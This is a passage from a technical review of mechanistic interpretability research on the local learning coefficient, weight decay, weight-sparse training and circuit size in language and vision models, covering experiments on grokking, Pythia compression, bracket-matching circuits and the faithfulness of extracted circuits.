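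They found that the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, as the generic formula predicts, even though networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant neurons added. If so, the LLC partly measures how a network carries out an algorithm, and comparing the LLCs of networks of different widths won't show which network has the simpler algorithm.

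### Modular addition with more frequencies

Earlier estimates, from a 2023 hackathon project that Cullen and colleagues cite, were much lower and depended less on width. For addition modulo p, the estimated LLC of networks that generalised was close to 8p (about 420 for p = 53), twice the researchers' theoretical value of 4p for a single circuit. Larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the estimates grew less than the networks did.

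The researchers also trained networks on random operations, which can only be memorised. For p up to 25, the LLC was close to the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, this gives about 500 for memorising, compared with 200 for generalising. The pattern was less clear for larger p, where the networks fitted their data less well. Because these estimates treat both kinds of network the same way, they are better evidence than the formulas that a rule has a lower LLC than a table.

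The number of frequencies made little difference to the LLC. At p = 53, networks used four to seven frequencies, but their LLC estimates were within about 10% of one another. This may be because each frequency provides its own way of solving the task. Similarly, the loss x²y² is low if either x or y is close to zero, and its LLC is ½, the same as for x² alone. The analogy is imperfect, because a network with several frequencies has a much lower loss than one with a single frequency. The researchers also expected the result to hold only for a limited range of weight decay strengths. Within that range, the LLC can't show which of two Fourier circuits uses fewer frequencies.

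### Does a lower LLC make a network easier to compress?

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes the link to description length precise. It proves that a sender can transmit n examples, together with the model used to encode them, at an extra cost of about Λ ln n compared with knowing the true distribution. A less formal argument gives the precision needed to store each of a network's d weights:

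bits per weight ≈ (Λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. For ε = 1/1,024, a network with no redundant weights has Λ = d/2 and needs 5 bits per weight. If Λ is only d/10, it needs 1 bit.

The researchers tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded all the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found how many values were needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits explained about 98% of the variation but excluded some checkpoints. Models with a higher LLC also tended to be harder to compress in other ways, such as by factorising their weight matrices.

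The Pythia results are good evidence that LLC estimates contain real information about large models, for which no exact values are known. But the LLC and the precision needed both rose during training, so they could be related only through a third property that also grows with training. The test also concerns the precision of the weights, not the number of neurons in use.

### Choosing an algorithm by changing its LLC

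Wang and Murfet used the LLC to influence which of two algorithms a transformer learns. The transformer had to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

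They measured how giving more weight to each training string would change the LLC of networks using each rule. They then created new strings of the types that affected the two rules most differently. Both rules give the correct answer on all the added strings, so the new data don't directly reveal which rule is intended. For each dataset, Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks:

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
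|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | raise it for nesting | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | raise it for counting | 49.7% |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Measurements on 15 existing networks confirmed that these strings raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly changed it for those that count.

The "almost equal" strings unexpectedly lowered the LLC of both kinds of network, but more for those that check nesting. This still changed the difference between the two in the intended direction, and more networks learned to check nesting.

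The experiment is the strongest evidence that LLC measurements can help predict what a network will learn. It doesn't show that the LLC caused the change, because the added strings also altered every gradient step. The 15 networks also had different LLCs on different datasets even though their weights were the same, so the LLC can't be a property of the circuit alone.

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet used related measurements on a language model with 3 million parameters. They changed the weight given to tokens that help form an induction circuit, which continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner.

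### From redundant weights to sparse connections

Bushnaq and colleagues offer the most direct argument that a low LLC can mean a sparser circuit. They identify three sources of redundancy in a network's weights:

- The activations in a layer use fewer independent directions than there are neurons.
- The gradients passed back to a layer use fewer independent directions than there are neurons.
- Several ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same examples.

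They proved that when redundancy comes from dependent activations or from neurons that are active together, a network can be rewritten with fewer connections and the same outputs on the training data. This removes at least one connection for every free direction in the weights. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons feeds into a layer of 50, but the first layer's activations use only 90 independent directions. If the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate, ten of the 100 neurons can be disconnected from the next layer, which removes 500 connections.

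The proof shows that a sparser version exists, but it doesn't show that training finds it. The rewriting may also require new coordinates for a layer, so the sparse connections may not be between the original neurons. And the method is awkward to apply when the redundancy is only approximate, as it is in real networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the standard LLC isn't ideal for studying circuits, because it doesn't distinguish between networks that have the same loss but compute different functions. They propose measuring how far a network's outputs move from their original values instead of how much the training loss rises.

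Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest using a fixed ε instead of letting it shrink to zero, so that nearly redundant weights count as redundant. For example, the loss 0.01x² + x⁴ behaves like x⁴ when ε is well above 0.0001, with an exponent of ¼. When ε is well below 0.0001, the loss behaves like x², with an exponent of ½. The choice of ε therefore affects how complex the network appears, and they leave open how to choose it.

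Dead neurons, which are inactive on every training example, are another source of redundancy and usually add nothing to the LLC. A fall in the LLC may therefore mean that neurons have died, making the network sparser without simplifying its algorithm. Counting the active neurons at each checkpoint would help to distinguish this from a change to a simpler algorithm. So would comparing the LLC with a circuit that researchers have already confirmed, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does in a large model.

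### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

The free-energy formula describes how Bayesian learning changes as the number of examples grows. In grokking, the dataset is fixed and the weights change during training. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory only to ask which solution is preferred, not when training will reach it.

SGD with a constant learning rate can behave approximately like Bayesian sampling, because the noise from small batches keeps the weights moving. But the approximation depends on assumptions about the noise, and SGD may never reach a solution with high Bayesian probability. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as favouring the parts of the Bayesian distribution that are easiest to reach. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, though they count their bracket experiment as evidence for it.

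*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to generalise. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and their delays were weakly related to the change in free energy, in the expected direction. In a second set-up, where a network could go through several transitions, the results didn't match the prediction.

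## Do the links hold for circuits in larger language and vision models?

In networks trained on natural images and text, weight decay affects how features are represented, but no published study appears to have tested whether it makes circuits smaller. In language models, the methods that most clearly reduce circuit size are those that explicitly remove connections. Curvature can help show which parts of a known circuit matter, but it doesn't show how large the circuit is.

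### Weight decay and feature quality in vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept, such as the red border of a traffic sign.

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a 2026 study, applied sparse autoencoders to 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic signs with different settings. Weight decay had the largest influence on how the autoencoders behaved, as judged by measures that include:

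- monosemanticity, which is high when each feature responds to a single concept;
- the number of dead features, meaning dictionary entries that never become active;
- cross-entropy recovery, which is the share of the network's performance that survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

For example, suppose a network's loss is 0.5 normally, 2.5 with a layer's activations removed, and 0.9 with the reconstruction in their place. Removing the activations raises the loss by 2.0, and the reconstruction recovers 1.6 of that, or 80%.

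In deep layers, recovery tended to be better where features were more monosemantic and fewer were dead. When the researchers varied weight decay in otherwise matched networks, they found a sharp threshold near 0.01, above which the autoencoders used a diverse set of features instead of reusing the same small set. The threshold may be specific to these networks, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

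*ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, compared 60 sparse autoencoders on five larger vision transformers. It also found that the underlying network matters a great deal, since most of the variation in quality came from the choice of transformer. Different quality measures could disagree, and the comparison doesn't isolate weight decay.

A network can have cleaner features without having smaller circuits. A sparse autoencoder might find one clean feature for "stop sign" whether the network computes it with five neurons or five hundred. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) similarly argue in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* that activations contain the features a circuit extracts but reveal little about how it extracts them. In the traffic-sign networks, stronger decay even increased the variety of features in use, so the result isn't evidence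 that decay leaves a network with fewer parts.

### Weight decay and overlapping features

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, is one suspected reason why circuits in ordinary language models are hard to separate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies it in a toy model trained to recover 1,000 features after compressing them into at most 100 dimensions.

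With strong weight decay, the model kept only the most frequent features, roughly as many as it had dimensions. With very weak or negative decay, it kept nearly all of them, and they overlapped. Negative decay here pushes each feature's weights towards a length of 1. Strong decay therefore reduced overlap by discarding rare features, and models with more overlap had lower loss.

The toy result doesn't transfer directly to language models. A weight decay of 0.1, the usual value for language models, was enough to produce weak superposition in the toy model. Yet Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined.

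Weight decay can encourage features that tend to occur together to share directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small autoencoders trained on natural text, in which related words form clusters and the months of the year form a circle. With weight decay, the clusters were visible over a wider range of hidden-layer sizes. The proposed explanation is that using shared directions takes smaller weights than filtering out the interference between words one by one. Simplicity here means low rank rather than fewer features or connections.

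### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.1 and obtained their compact circuits by zeroing all but the largest weights after every training step. The share of weights they kept started at 100% and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. AdamW still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough.

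This rule limits the number of nonzero weights, however useful they are, whereas weight decay only shrinks them. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. Shrinking them by 10% leaves 0.81, 0.27 and 0.045, so every connection remains. Keeping only the largest leaves 0.9, 0 and 0. Under weight decay, the gradient can also maintain any number of useful weights.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that still let the model reach a chosen loss, usually 0.15. They froze every other node at its average activation.

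Measuring circuit size in edges probably accounts for part of the sixteenfold difference between sparse models and dense models with a similar loss. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes, and the search removes nodes rather than individual edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful. Counting nodes instead would avoid this.

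The resulting circuits can be easy to read. One with 12 nodes closes a Python string with the right quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

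Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. In another task, the model must decide whether a list is nested inside another list, and its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that dense models may use a similar method, though not necessarily with as few parts.

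Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros disrupt this. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

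Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever train frontier models directly in this way. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Small circuits can be misleading

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on models trained on simple English stories and counted nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the reduction in circuit size isn't entirely due to counting edges.

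However, the search can find a small circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit for it that had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes.

Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had opposite genders in the prompts used in the search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, one full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits extracted from it gave the right answer almost no probability.

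Circuit size also depends on what replaces the deleted activations. Drori used zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than the averages used by Gao and colleagues. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes instead of 10, though those circuits may have been more faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence that doesn't depend on extracting a circuit. They set one MLP weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

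| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same architecture. Forced sparsity made individual weights easier to interpret, but most non-zero weights still had no short description that passed.

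### Sparse attention in a 7-billion-parameter model

Researchers can also impose sparsity explicitly after ordinary training, using much less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added on-off gates to the attention connections between tokens in trained language models. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit.

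In OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the average attention head ended up using 0.44% of its possible connections, while the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo's original training had evidently left many attention connections that the model could do without. Across the models and tasks tested, the number of attention heads a circuit needed fell by as much as three-quarters, and the number of edges by as much as 99%.

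Dense models may have fairly compact circuits in their MLP layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. This shows that compact circuits don't always require explicit sparsity, but not that weight decay produces them.

### The missing comparison

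No published study appears to compare circuit sizes between language models that differ only in weight decay or only in flatness. The closest experiments measured other properties and did not trace circuits. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay lowered the rank of attention matrices and made different kinds of input easier to separate with a linear boundary. Muhtar and colleagues counted weights near zero.

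*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuit sizes across Pythia language models of different sizes. The circuits used 30.9% of the possible edges in the model with 70 million parameters and 2.8% in the one with 1.4 billion. The larger model's circuits could still have more edges in total, if that model has more than about 11 times as many possible edges as the smaller one.

A comparison of circuits across weight decay settings would have to use the same extraction method throughout. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in synthetic logical proofs. When they compared the most important attention heads, the circuits of a dense and a sparse model seemed to overlap strongly. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally important heads at random, and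 was low when they compared connections instead of heads.

### Curvature in a bracket-matching circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun compared a circuit with the loss landscape around it. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model trained on natural text, handles the artificial task of closing nested brackets correctly. The model has 144 components, counting each attention head and each MLP block as one.

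They first identified 26 components as the circuit by deleting and restoring parts of the model, without using any measure of curvature. In their account, the circuit encodes the brackets, tracks which ones are open, looks up the type needed next and produces the answer. To check this, they removed the directions in the activations that track the open brackets, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

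Ji and colleagues then measured how sharply the model's predictions change when each component's weights move slightly. Their main measure was the trace of the Fisher matrix, which here is the Hessian of the difference between the original and altered predictions. They computed it for all 144 components at 154 points in training. They also estimated each component's LLC.

At the end of training, deleting a component tended to have a larger effect if its LLC estimate was higher (rank correlation 0.64). During training, changes in a component's trace correlated with changes in its importance. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and a second set of inputs gave similar results.

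Most of the relationship during training was common to the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the importance of a typical component instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. The correlation was only slightly stronger inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49). At the end of training it was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

Another measure, the curvature with respect to scaling a component's whole output up or down, tracked importance almost perfectly and was specific to each component. But scaling an output down slightly partly deletes it, so the close match is not surprising.

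These measurements don't show how large the circuit is. Ji and colleagues studied only one circuit, without comparing it to a smaller or larger one for the same task, and they did not vary weight decay. Their results also make it harder to interpret flatness as a sign of a simple mechanism, because a component can be flat when the task doesn't use it, and the components the task does use tend to be sharper.

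### Finding subnetworks from gradients

Chrisman and colleagues use the slope of the landscape, rather than its curvature, to look for circuits. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), assumes that each input uses only part of the network. It has three steps:

1. For each input, pick another input at random and calculate how changing each weight would alter the difference between the first input's output and the second's. This gives a gradient.
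2. Express each gradient as a combination of directions in weight space, where each direction represents a possible subnetwork.
3. Adjust the directions until a small number of them can approximately reconstruct any one gradient.

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on a toy network that compresses five features into two hidden dimensions and then recovers them. L3D found five subnetworks, one for each feature. Moving the weights along a subnetwork's direction mainly affected the outputs for inputs that contained the corresponding feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference when several features are present at once.

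The other toy networks were harder because their subnetworks shared weights, had higher rank or computed squares. Chrisman and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery of the subnetworks in their toy models, and preliminary results for a real transformer and an image classifier.

L3D builds sparsity into its search, so it doesn't test whether training produces sparse circuits. The researchers choose in advance how many subnetworks to look for, their rank and what share of them is used for each input. Each subnetwork is a direction in weight space that can involve many neurons, so finding five subnetworks doesn't mean any of them is small.
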